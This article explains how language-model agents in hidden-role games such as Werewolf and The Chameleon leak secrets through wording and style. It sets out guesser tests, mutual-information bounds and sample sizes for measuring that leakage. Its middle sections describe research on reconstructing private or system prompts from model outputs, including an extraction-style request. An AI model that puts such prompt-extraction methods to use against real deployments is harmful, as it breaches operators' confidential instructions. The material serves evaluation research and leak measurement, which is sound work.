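# How language-model agents give away hidden information through wording and style, and the constraints used to limit it

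## Hidden-information games between language models, and what counts as a leak

In a hidden-information game, some players know things that others do not, and winning depends on finding those things out or keeping them secret. Examples include poker and party games in which a group talks, accuses and votes to find a hidden opponent. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play these party games against one another. The models play in writing, and what they write can reveal a secret.

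An *agent* here is a language model together with its own *private prompt*, taking turns in a conversation. The private prompt holds the instructions and facts that only this agent receives, such as its role or the secret word. The *shared transcript* consists of the public messages that every agent can read. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) runs 22 social games on one engine. At each turn, its prompt template gives the agent a description of the game, the agent's goal, its secret if it has one, and the earlier messages it may see. The agent then returns a single move. The engine treats every message as public, team or private. In Werewolf, day discussion goes to everyone still alive, the werewolves' night votes go to the werewolves, and a seer's inspection result goes to the seer alone.

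If the engine delivers messages correctly, information in one agent's private prompt can reach another agent only through public messages and visible moves such as votes. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions facial expressions and speaking tempo, which people playing in person can also observe but these agents cannot.

Researchers use these games mainly because the rules decide who won. Most social interaction has no such clear result, as He and colleagues point out, so evaluators often ask another language model to grade the conversation, and such graders are known to favour long answers and their own output. A questionnaire about what a character in a story believes needs no grader, but it cannot test play over many turns. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025)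 give a more practical reason, which is that agents now work in settings such as negotiation, where they must keep information from opponents, pass it to partners, and tell the two apart. Both reasons assume that the hidden information does not leak. If werewolves write longer sentences than villagers and the villagers notice, a village victory is weak evidence of how well anyone reasoned.

### Four games

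**Werewolf**, also played as Mafia, sets a small group of werewolves, who know their teammates, against a larger group of villagers, who know nobody's role but their own. At night the werewolves secretly choose a victim, and by day everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. The village wins by removing all the werewolves. In most versions, the werewolves win once they are as numerous as everyone else. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven players: two werewolves, three villagers, a guard, who can protect someone from attack, and a seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a twelve-player Chinese version with more special roles. The central secret is who the werewolves are, because once the village knows, it can vote them off without further deduction. The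 seer's identity is also hidden from the werewolves. A seer who becomes recognisable is the obvious next victim, and the village then loses its best source of evidence.

In **The Chameleon**, all players see a category and a list of candidate words. Everyone except one player, the chameleon, learns which candidate is the secret word, but they don't know who the chameleon is. Each player gives a one-word clue, in random order, and then all of them vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by guessing the word in a single attempt. A chameleon who has worked out the word can therefore win even if caught, and one whose identity is revealed before the vote can still win by guessing the word. Karabag and colleagues left out the discussion before the vote, while He and colleagues gave each player one turn to speak in it.

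In **Undercover**, also called Who Is the Spy, most players receive the same word, and a minority, the undercover players, receive a similar one. In an example from *Leveraging Word Guessing Games*, the words are "BERT" and "GPT". Each side's word is secret from the other side, and players aren't told which side they are on. In each round, players take turns describing their words without using any character of the word or repeating an earlier description, then vote someone out. If a description gives away the majority word, the undercover players can learn what to imitate. He et al. record a game in which the majority held "telescope" and two undercover players held "microscope". After a majority player mentioned an observatory, an undercover player talked about observatories too, and the undercover side won.

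In **Spyfall**, the secret is a place instead of a word. Every player except the spy knows the location, and the players question one another to find out who is bluffing. The spy tries to stay unnoticed and work out the location. In the published game, a clock limits the round and the spy may stop play to guess the location. The version by He and colleagues removes both features and ends the round with a vote. If a player names the location, the spy learns the one fact that only the others knew and can then answer any question as well as they can.

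### A fact, a role, a model

These games contain two kinds of secret by design. One is a *fact*, such as the word, the location, or the result of an inspection. The other is a *role*, such as werewolf, seer, chameleon, or spy. The two are often linked, since the chameleon and the Spyfall spy are the players who don't know the fact. A vague clue from a player who knows the word protects the word but also makes that player look like the chameleon.

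The third secret, which no rulebook covers, is *which model is speaking*. A reader may be able to tell language models apart by their habits of wording, or *model fingerprint*. Cui and colleagues, whose games involved twelve models, gave each model its own baseline before comparing werewolves with villagers. This indirectly supports treating the fingerprint as a separate source of information, because without the adjustment, one model's habit could be mistaken for a habit of werewolves.

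Model identity matters most when the experimental design ties it to the role, as it does in several common designs. In SOCIALGYM's hidden-role games, one model plays everyone on one team and a different model plays everyone on the other. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games* uses three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo and always makes the model under test the spy. Karabag and colleagues gave all the non-chameleons the same model and, in one of their two main conditions, made GPT-5 the chameleon whichever model the others used. An agent that could recognise the odd model out in such a game would find the hidden opponent without using the clues. These designs make sense for ranking models, but anyone using them to study deduction has to rule out this shortcut.

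### Content leaks and stylistic leaks

A *leak* is anything in the public messages that lets a reader guess a secret more accurately than the rules of the game are meant to allow. A *content leak* comes through a message's meaning, while a *stylistic leak* comes through its word choice, hedging, length, tone, punctuation or layout. Agents can also pass information deliberately through secret codes, but the subject here is unintended leakage.

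Li and colleagues worked with a version of Werewolf that separates what a speaker means from how it is worded. The software stores each utterance as a predicate, a formal record of what the speaker is doing, such as estimating another player's role or recommending a vote. It then turns the predicate into an ordinary sentence, which is all the other players see. An experimenter can therefore change the sentence without changing the predicate. This suggests a practical test for any leak, which is to reword the message without changing its meaning. If the secret can still be recovered, the leak was in the content.

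Three invented messages show how the test works. The first two come from a game of The Chameleon with discussion, where the category is fruit and the secret word is "grape".

The statement "My clue was fine, because everyone knows grapes grow on a vine" contains the secret word. This is the plainest kind of content leak, and any faithful paraphrase would still reveal the word. A filter that searches for the word would catch it.

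The clue "Think of monks, cellars and Champagne" doesn't contain the word "grape", but hardly any other fruit on the list fits it. This too is a content leak, because the association carries the information and would survive rewording. A word filter would miss it. The severity of the leak depends on how many words on the list fit the clue. If no other fruit on the list makes wine, the clue gives away the answer as fully as the word itself would. *MAgÏC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives two milder clues for the same word, one about making wine and one that calls it "small and round". The second also fits cherries and blueberries.

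The third message comes from Werewolf: "I am completely sure of one thing, which is that perhaps we should all wait a little before judging Player 4." Nothing in it concerns the speaker's role, and an honest villager could mean every word. But suppose that, with this model, only werewolves combine assurance and hesitation in this way, while villagers write "Too early to judge Player 4." A reader who has seen enough earlier games could then identify the werewolf, while a newcomer would notice only that the sentence is wordy. The leak is stylistic, because the shorter version means the same thing and would not reveal the werewolf. Real differences are weaker. Cui and colleagues found that werewolves use somewhat more words of certainty and also more words of uncertainty than villagers, but this is a tendency across thousands of messages and does not identify the speaker of any single one.

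Sometimes the test cannot separate wording from content. A one-word clue has no wording apart from its content, so changing the word changes the clue. In longer messages, a single phrase can be both style and content. One werewolf in Cui and colleagues' games called two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence". A dictionary of emotional language counts the Chinese word for "too" as intensified feeling, which looks like style, but the phrase is also an argument about whether to believe somebody's claim.

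Roles also differ in what they have to talk about, which Cui and colleagues call the role-topic confound. For example, seers report inspections, while villagers have none to report. A simple text classifier distinguished the village's special roles from its ordinary villagers with about 90% accuracy. Both groups are on the same side and neither has a werewolf's reason to lie, so the classifier was not detecting deception. Much of what it detected may have been subject matter. For this reason, the main comparison leaves out the special roles and compares ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers.

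Politeness adds another difficulty, because hinting at a claim changes its style and also weakens it. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 13 messages as hints, and two researchers checked the results without knowing which style had been requested. Both judged the meaning intact in only one of the 13, compared with 12 of 13 rewrites that softened the message with deference. The sample is tiny, and the researchers agreed poorly about meaning overall, with one reporting far more losses than the other. Even so, if a leak disappears when a direct accusation becomes a hint, the leak cannot safely be called stylistic, because part of the accusation may have disappeared too.

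### Why silence is no remedy

All of these games require players to reveal some information, so the definition of a leak depends on what players are meant to reveal under the rules. Players who know the word in The Chameleon must show one another that they know it. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games* expects the majority in Undercover to remind teammates which side they are on. The useful measure is how much a message helps allies for a given amount of information revealed to opponents.

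Karabag and colleagues work this out for The Chameleon with *N* players and *K* candidate words. At one extreme, the non-chameleons say nothing informative and all vote for the first speaker. They catch the chameleon with probability 1/*N*, and it then guesses the word wrongly with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*, so the non-chameleons win with probability (*K* − 1)/(*NK*), or about 23% with four players and 16 words. At the other extreme, each secret word has its own unmistakable clue, so the chameleon learns the word from any honest clue and the others lose even when they catch it.

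A strategy between the two does better. Each non-chameleon answers with a shortened list of candidates that still contains the secret word. The chameleon has to shorten the list blindly and may expose itself by removing the secret word, while the others keep several candidates on the list until the end. With four players and 15 words, this strategy guarantees the non-chameleons a win in about 33% of games by the study's formula, compared with 23% for saying nothing. The players must agree on the scheme in advance and answer with lists, which the real game does not allow, so the result proves only that controlled disclosure can beat silence. Language models in the same study mostly did worse than even the silent strategy because they gave too much away.

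A Werewolf experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replayed 270 games without the discussion phase, so the seer could no longer share what it had learned. The proportion of the other villagers' votes cast against werewolves fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Preventing leaks by banning all discussion would therefore help the werewolves.

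The rules of a game seldom state how much players are meant to disclose, so whoever runs it has to decide this and tell the agents. He et al. acknowledge such a gap in their version of The Chameleon. The rules list the chameleon among the players in the discussion, but the prompt includes no warning to the others that the chameleon reads their messages. Some of the models that named the secret word may not have realised the chameleon would see it, rather than misjudged how much their wording revealed. An organiser who finds such disclosures should check the private prompt before blaming the model.

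## How private instructions show in public wording

A language model writes a message one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text it has received and written so far. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. For an agent in a game, that text includes the private prompt. If *s* is the private prompt, *h* the shared transcript so far, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens of the new message, the probability of the whole message is

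P(*y* | *s*, *h*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*, *h*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *s*, *h*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *s*, *h*)

Two agents of the same model, speaking at the same point in a game, have the same *h* but a different *s*. Unless that difference leaves every probability unchanged, they draw their messages from different distributions, even when both are trying to say the same thing. Each token also affects the probabilities of those after it, so a small difference early in a message can lead to quite different sentences. An instruction to hide the role adds text to *s*, but the role is still there and still affects the probabilities. The added text shifts them again, though not necessarily towards those of an innocent player.

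Suppose a villager and a werewolf are each completing the sentence "I find Player 4's story …" and can choose from only three words. The probabilities are invented.

| Word | Villager | Werewolf | Chance that the speaker is a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| strange | 0.3 | 0.3 | 33% |
| suspicious | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |

The last column shows the chance that the speaker is a werewolf, as estimated by a villager in a seven-player game with two werewolves. Two of the six other players are werewolves, so before anyone speaks the chance for each is 33%. If a player says "suspicious", Bayes' rule raises that player's chance to (1/3 × 0.4) ÷ (1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 50%. "Strange" is equally likely from either role, so it leaves the chance at 33%. The three words mean nearly the same thing here, so the leak is stylistic.

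A single word is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many words. With these figures, each word from a werewolf multiplies the odds that the speaker is a werewolf by about 1.13 on average (the geometric mean). After 20 words, the odds typically rise from 1:2 to about 6:1, a probability of 86%. This assumes that the word choices are independent, which they are not in a conversation, and that the reader has seen enough earlier games to estimate the figures in the table.

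Changing the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, doesn't remove the problem. At temperature zero the routine always takes the most likely word, so every villager in the example would write "odd" and every werewolf "suspicious", and that one word would give the role away. If both roles had the same most likely word, it wouldn't distinguish them.

### Prompt words that colour unrelated text

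Details in a prompt affect a model's wording even when they are irrelevant to the task. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect *semantic leakage*. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When a prompt said that a man liked koalas, the completion gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. Even a sense of a word that the prompt doesn't use can affect the output. After a sentence in which a woman got cold feet before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

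Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts that each contained such a concept, along with a matching control prompt for each that lacked it. They checked which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to the concept. If the concept had no influence, the continuation from the prompt containing it would be closer half the time. Across 13 GPT and Llama models and three automatic measures of similarity, it was closer in 61% to 86% of cases. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, two annotators who did not know the purpose of the experiment put the rate at about 67%, while the automatic measures gave 71% to 77%.

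Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than their base versions, which matters because game agents are instruction-following models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that such training rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones, but did not test this. The Llama models also leaked most at temperature zero, while the GPT models showed no clear trend across temperatures.

An agent given the word "telescope" could drift towards stars and lenses in the same way, without mentioning telescopes. It is unclear how often this would happen in a game, because the researchers chose prompts that invite associations, never told the models to hide the concept, and used models from 2024 or earlier.

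### Working back from the text to the prompt

Even a very slight change to a prompt can have a detectable effect. *AgentProv* (2026), a study of how to check which model a provider is really running, compared the outputs of five open-weight models, each with and without a system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In three of the five, a system message consisting of a single space was enough to make a statistical test indicate a different model. The test, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares two collections of completions character by character. An auditor would consider this result a false alarm, because the model hadn't changed, but for someone running a game it is evidence that trivial changes to private text can measurably alter public text. The test needs many samples, however, and doesn't identify what the private text was.

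*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that an organiser could apply to two role prompts. The tester draws the same number of responses from each prompt, scores how similar they are, and calculates how far the two groups differ. The tester then shuffles the prompt labels many times and recalculates the difference each time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the original, the prompts probably lead to different outputs. The paper uses a score based on meaning, and according to the paper, a negative result rules out only differences that the score can detect. Two roles could therefore show no difference on this test and still differ in punctuation or hedging.

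Testing for stylistic leaks therefore requires measuring style. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) counted words in psychological and grammatical categories, measured sentiment and vocabulary variety, and compared the distribution of each feature between two bodies of text. They could tell language models apart using these simple features. They were also interested in text that an attacker inserts into a prompt to shift the overall sentiment of the responses while each response looks normal. A role prompt could have the same effect, and someone reading one message at a time would not notice it.

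*PromptKeeper* (2024) tests a single response for leaks. It calculates the response's average log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, and checks whether that value is more typical of responses written without the system prompt or of responses that leak it. The check requires the system prompt, so it suits the organiser rather than a rival player.

Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the prompt itself. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) did so from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token, which players in a game never see. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, needed only the text of the model's responses. They trained a small model on 30,000 prompts, each with 64 responses from Llama 2 Chat, and then gave it responses to prompts it had not seen. The reconstructions were very close in meaning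 to the originals (a cosine similarity of 96.7, where identical texts score 100), and 21% matched word for word. Using more than 64 responses barely improved the results. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) presents a method that needs no training and only five responses.

These results don't mean that a player can read an opponent's private prompt. Many of the prompts were questions, and answers tend to repeat much of the question, so part of what the method recovered was stated openly in the answers. To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues used requests such as "Give me 16 short sentences that best describe yourself", which a player with the werewolf role would be unlikely to answer frankly. All the responses also came from one unchanged prompt, whereas a player's messages in a game follow a transcript that keeps changing.

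A player has an easier task in one respect, because it needs to infer only the role, not the exact text of the prompt. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, point out that many different prompts can lead to similar responses, which makes exact reconstruction hard. A player can still identify a werewolf if all the plausible prompts are werewolf prompts. The ambiguity therefore protects the secret only when villager prompts would have produced the same messages.

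### A shopper's budget in the shopper's questions

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a buyer agent's conversation with a seller agent would reveal the most that the customer was willing to pay. The buyer agent is supposed to act on this secret, which makes it similar to a hidden role. The agent shopped for wireless headphones and talked with the seller for up to four turns. The seller had five products, priced from about $50 to $400, and the researchers set the customer's limit at six levels between $50 and $500.

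In one condition, the buyer's private prompt described a customer without giving a dollar figure. The $50 customer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and the $500 customer was an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home system. In the other condition, the prompt gave the customer's maximum budget as a number, with strict orders to keep it confidential. Each budget level had 60 conversations in each condition, for a total of 720. A separate agent then read each conversation, without seeing the private prompt or the price list, and estimated the customer's maximum budget.

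With the descriptions, average estimates ran from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. The slope of the estimates against the intended values was 1.00, so each extra dollar of willingness to pay raised the estimate by about a dollar. With the confidential number, average estimates ran from $111 to $222, and the slope was only 0.21.

The researchers ran further trials to find the source of the signal. Removing all financial words from the customer descriptions lowered the slope to 0.85. In another trial, they left the descriptions unchanged and had a model delete every reference to the customer's job, possessions, lifestyle and finances from the finished conversations. The slope was still 0.93. They conclude that the signal lies in how the agent shops, for example whether it hesitates over a $40 difference or asks about the headphones' electrical impedance. They call this *role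 coherence*, meaning that the agent behaves consistently with its assigned character.

Much of this counts as content under the paraphrase test, because a question about impedance is still about impedance however the agent words it. The deletion was also incomplete, since one edited opening still asks for something "reasonably priced". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a private description affects which questions an agent asks, but weaker evidence that it affects style. Researchers have also directly varied the identity prompt of a Werewolf agent, which is closer to the situation in a game.

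Alavi and Nozari's claim that no instruction in the prompt can close this channel is less certain than they suggest, because they never told an agent with a customer description to conceal how much the customer would pay. The two conditions differ in both the kind of secret and whether the agent was told to keep it, so either or both could explain the gap between 1.00 and 0.21. Rewording the buyer's instructions without changing their meaning made no difference, with slopes of 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every part, including the reader's, and another model might have read the conversations less well.

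The confidential budget did not stay entirely hidden. The average estimates rose with the true budget at every step but one, where they barely changed, and the slope was positive (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.26). The researchers consider this signal too weak to be useful to a seller. It could still matter in a game, where a player may need only a slight advantage over chance when choosing whom to vote out.

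### Longer conversations and reasoning models

A secret affects how likely an agent is to choose each wording, so a reader can infer more about it from a longer conversation. A longer conversation also gives the agent more chances to state a private fact outright. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured outright disclosure in conversations between two agents. Each agent represented one of ten fictional people, with an average of 147 personal facts per person, and the sender contacted the receiver about a task such as applying for a loan. Some facts were necessary for the task and others were inappropriate to share. The leakage rate is the proportion of inappropriate facts that were disclosed at any point in the conversation.

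Without privacy instructions, the leak rate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking roughly tripled, from about 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six. An appendix table gives the same results as 15.8% and 49.5%, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels. Llama 3.1 8B leaked only 1.4 times as much over six turns as over one, and Qwen3-8B did not leak more. With a prompt that told the agents to consider whether each disclosure suited its context, the increase for Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from threefold to about one and a half times.

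In six-turn conversations, the leakage rate per turn peaked in the first or second turn for almost every model and then declined. If games follow the same pattern, cutting a discussion from six rounds to three would remove less than half of the disclosures.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, leaked slightly more than similar models without that stage. The rates were 4.0% versus 3.6% for the Qwen3 4B pair and 2.2% versus 1.8% for the 8B pair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that private facts are more likely to reach the reply if they appear in the reasoning. Some designers try to reduce this risk by using separate model calls for reasoning and speech. The experiment did not isolate this cause. The reasoning versions also shared more of the required facts, particularly in the 8B pair, so they may have disclosed more overall. All seven sender models were open-weight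 and of modest size by current standards.

### When a hint counts as a leak

These rates depend heavily on what the grader counts as a disclosure. In *Loose Lips*, a model receives the private facts and the conversation, divides each fact into components, and marks the ones stated in the text. A full disclosure states every component, and a partial one states at least one. The main results include only full disclosures. Under the grading prompt's rule that "Inferences and implications do not count", the grader would not count the shopper's hesitation over $40 as a disclosure of the budget.

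*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) counts hints as well as verbatim disclosures in 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents with private information that bears on the outcome. GPT-5 reads each finished conversation and judges whether each private item has become inferable. Verbatim disclosure counts as full leakage, and incomplete information or a harmful hint counts as partial leakage. When the prompts specified what to keep private, GPT-5 agents fully leaked 5.0% of the items and partially leaked another 20.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agents fully leaked 10.2% and partially leaked another 40.5%. The abstract reports 35.1% leakage for GPT-5 despite explicit instructions, but the results table lists that figure under the condition without them.

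Hints and fragments made up four-fifths of the measured leakage for both models. A grader that ignored hints would have given GPT-5 a leakage rate between 5% and 25%, depending on how many of the partial leaks stated part of the secret outright. "Partial" also means different things in the two studies, so their percentages are not comparable.

In one *MAGPIE* negotiation, a dean knows of a pending $15 million donation for a centre on AI and society, and must not mention it. In a discussion about hiring, she says that AI ethics research is attracting attention from funding agencies. The *MAGPIE* grader labels this a partial leak. Under the *Loose Lips* rule it would probably not count as a leak, because she mentions neither the donation nor the centre.

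The stricter rule misses any secret that a listener can infer without hearing it stated, so it would miss most of the clues in The Chameleon. The looser rule can flag leaks that aren't there, because the grader already knows the secret. Juneja and colleagues include it in the question, asking, for instance, whether one can infer that a certain chairman has a personal financial interest in a project. A grader who knows the secret may see a leak in a remark that others would find ordinary, such as a dean's praise for AI ethics research, which many deans might offer with no donation pending.

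Both graders would also miss most stylistic leaks, because each judges one conversation at a time. Comparing conversations would show whether the dean praises AI ethics research because of the donation in her private prompt. Researchers could rerun the negotiation many times without the donation in that prompt and count how often she still praises the research.

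## Measuring leakage and testing whether a constraint reduces it

Counting how often the dean praises AI ethics research works only because somebody already suspects that remark, and the organiser of a game seldom knows which words to watch. A more general method uses a *guesser*, which is a model, classifier or person who tries to infer the secret from the public messages alone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) similarly treat an attribute such as a writer's age as leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it more accurately than chance. In a game, the guesser's success counts as a leak only when it exceeds what the rules intend.

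### The guesser test

1. State the secret and who must not learn it. Hiding the werewolves from the villagers and hiding the seer from the werewolves need separate tests, since the werewolves know their teammates and have fewer players to choose from.
2. Work out the chance level, which is the success to expect if the messages carry no information.
3. Give the guesser the public messages and nothing else. Leave out private prompts, night votes and the agents' written reasoning, and also model names if the players don't see them.
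4. Score the guesser on games it did not learn from.
5. Switch the constraint on, play again, and repeat the test with a guesser that has learned from constrained games.

The third step is easy to get wrong. When Cui and colleagues asked language models to judge whether a message came from a werewolf, the prompt named the model that wrote it. Naming the model suits a study of how each model changes with its role, but players in an anonymous game would have less information.

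The chance level depends on the mix of messages. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, a guesser that calls everyone a villager is right 71% of the time without reading any messages. Cui and colleagues took 20 werewolf messages and 20 villager messages from each of 12 models, which sets the chance level at 50% and prevents a guesser from using the model's identity as a clue to the role. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their test data for a similar reason. In one of their data sets, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones, so a classifier could have predicted gender fairly well just by detecting whether a tweet was positive or negative.

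The test also needs a rule for scoring unusable answers. Cui and colleagues count them as errors, which prevents a guesser from improving its score by skipping hard cases but can make it look less accurate than it is. In one run, a judge gave a recognisable answer to only 317 of 480 questions and scored 43.8% overall, although it was right on about 66% of those it answered. Reporting both figures avoids this problem.

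Accuracy also depends on how suspicious a message must be before the guesser calls it a werewolf's. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this dependence if the guesser gives each message a suspicion score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen werewolf message scores higher than a randomly chosen villager message, with ties counting as half. Suppose two werewolf messages score 0.7 and 0.4, and two villager messages score 0.5 and 0.2. The werewolf message scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, whatever the proportion of werewolves.

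### Mutual information

Neither accuracy nor AUC makes it easy to compare different kinds of secret. Being right 30% of the time is worse than chance for two equally common roles, but nearly five times chance for 16 candidate words. *Mutual information* puts both on one scale. It is the average amount by which reading the transcript reduces uncertainty about the secret. If *S* is the secret and *T* the transcript,

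I(*S*; *T*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *T*)

H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the secret before reading the transcript, −Σ p(*s*) log₂ p(*s*), measured in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely roles and 4 bits for 16 equally likely words. H(*S* | *T*) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading, for an ideal reader who knows the exact probability of each secret given each transcript. The mutual information ranges from zero, when the transcript carries no information about the secret, to H(*S*), when the transcript always reveals it.

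Nobody has those exact probabilities, but a real guesser provides a lower bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the argument for a different problem, which was how much grammatical information a language model's internal representations contain. Applied to a game, it starts with the probability that the guesser gave to the true secret each time. The average of −log₂ of these probabilities is the guesser's cross-entropy, H_q(*S* | *T*). This is larger than H(*S* | *T*) by an amount that measures how far the guesser's probabilities are from the true ones, and that amount is never negative. Therefore

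I(*S*; *T*) ≥ H(*S*) − H_q(*S* | *T*)

Suppose the two roles are equally common, and a guesser always gives one of them a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, so each message leaks at least 0.03 bits. A better guesser, right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, raises the estimate to 0.12 bits for the same messages. The organiser should use the strongest guesser available, because messages may leak information even when a weaker guesser does no better than chance.

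The bound applies to new games, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of it. The guesser's score on its own training messages does not give a bound. In one of Cui and colleagues' checks, classifiers trained on one model's messages recognised the role in 95.9% of those messages, but in only 52.7% of messages from other models. The change of model accounts for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

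A milder form of the problem arises when the training and test data contain messages from the same game, because a guesser can then learn who accused whom in that game. Cui and colleagues warn that their main classifiers have this weakness, so the roughly 90% accuracy in telling special roles from ordinary villagers may overstate how well they would do on unseen games. Putting all of a game's messages in either the training or the test data solves this.

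### How weak signs add up

The odds calculation used earlier for single words also works for a phrase that a player repeats. Suppose a villager thinks a player has a 25% chance of being a werewolf, and that a phrase is twice as common in werewolves' messages as in villagers'. The odds start at 1:3 and double each time the player uses the phrase, to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3. The probability rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% after one, two and three uses.

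As in the earlier example, the occurrences must be independent given the player's role. But agents read their own earlier messages and may repeat themselves. If an agent that has used the phrase once will almost always use it again, whatever its role, the later occurrences add almost no evidence and the suspicion stays near 40%.

Messages without the phrase are also evidence. Suppose the phrase appears in 20% of werewolves' messages and 10% of villagers'. Each message without it multiplies the odds that the player is a werewolf by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If a player uses the phrase in one of five messages, the probability that they are a werewolf rises only from 25% to 29%. Counting only the message with the phrase would put it at 40%.

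Cui and colleagues combined evidence across a speaker's turns in real games, using a dictionary score for emotionally intensified language. The AUC was 0.559 for the first turn, 0.586 for the first two and 0.642 for the first three. Players with fewer turns drop out of the later figures, so some of the rise may come from comparing different players.

Combining more messages doesn't always make a writer easier to identify. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, had an AI assistant rewrite people's messages and tested whether software could still identify the writers. With 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every writer, but accuracy on the rewritten messages levelled off at about 50% however many the software combined. An error that affects all of a writer's messages in the same way doesn't average out. The guesser is therefore worth testing on everything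 a player wrote in a game as well as on single messages, since opponents see the whole transcript.

### Separating style from content

A guesser with the full text will use the topic if it helps, which can make a useful constraint look ineffective. The main program in Malik and Awan's study identified bloggers 81.5% of the time before rewriting and 15% of the time after heavy rewriting. For Reuters journalists, each of whom covered one beat, the same rewriting lowered accuracy by one percentage point, from 71%. A separate test using only *function words*, such as "of" and "that", became much less accurate, which shows that the journalists' style had changed too, but their subject matter still identified them.

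One control is to mask the topic by replacing player names, role titles, candidate words and their obvious associations with neutral placeholders. When Malik and Awan similarly removed names in sign-offs and quoted text from a collection of office emails, the accuracy of a classifier based on words and character sequences fell from 94% to 85%. Part of its accuracy had therefore come from the removed text rather than from personal style.

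A stricter control gives the guesser only function-word counts, punctuation, sentence lengths and layout. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) gives an example with 17 writers. A simple function-word classifier ranked a document's true author first, with a probability of 0.18 against a chance level of 0.06. After software translated the document into German and back into English, the classifier ranked the author third. The example covers only one document, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

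Wang also advises having several thousand words of earlier writing from each candidate and usually at least several hundred words in the disputed text. The game platform in Cui and colleagues' study cuts messages off at 240 characters, so a function-word guesser there would need to combine many of them. The earlier writing must also resemble the disputed text in genre and register. For a game, this means training the guesser on games with the same rules, language and length limit.

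Malik and Awan tested what their programs relied on by shuffling the words in each text. Their main program's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.5%, while a general-purpose model's fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%, which suggests that the general-purpose model was mostly recognising subject matter. Shuffling detects only reliance on word order, so it would not affect a classifier that measures style by counting function words.

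Masking can't remove every difference in what players have to talk about, so the comparison should also involve players with the same speaking duties. Cui and colleagues, for example, compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers. Some difference in subject matter remained because their comparison included werewolves who falsely claimed to be the seer.

Even ordinary players may be responding to different events, so Cui and colleagues held the public context fixed. They took 200 points in real games where a villager had spoken and showed six models up to eight of the preceding messages. Each model then wrote the next message three times: as a villager, as a werewolf told to speak like a villager, and as a werewolf told to avoid suspicion. The rest of the prompt was identical, so earlier events in the game cannot explain a systematic difference in wording. But the role and the speaking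 goal changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

A sign that remains after all these controls may still be specific to one game. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed research on deception in people's writing and found five studies that linked it to frequent first-person pronouns and four that linked it to infrequent ones. They concluded that there was no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of content. An organiser should therefore test the guesser on a different model or a different version of the game before calling a pattern "werewolf style".

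### How many messages the test needs

The number of messages depends on the smallest leak worth detecting. For a chance level of 50%, the usual approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference from chance. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 55% accuracy from 50% therefore takes 784 messages. Telling 60% from 50% takes only 196, because doubling the difference divides the number by four.

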